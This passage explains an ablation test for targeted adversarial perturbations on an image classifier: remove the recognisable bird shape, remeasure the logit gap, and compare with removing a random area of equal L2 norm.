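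A last test is to remove the part of a perturbation that people recognise and measure the logit gap again. Suppose the source class leads the target by 6 on the original image, and the target leads by 4 after adding a targeted perturbation that contains a faint bird. If the source leads by 5 once the bird is removed, the visible shape caused most of the change. If the target still leads by 3, the network was mainly responding to something else in the perturbation. Removing a random area with the same L2 norm as the bird would show how much of the change after removing the bird comes from weakening the perturbation in general.
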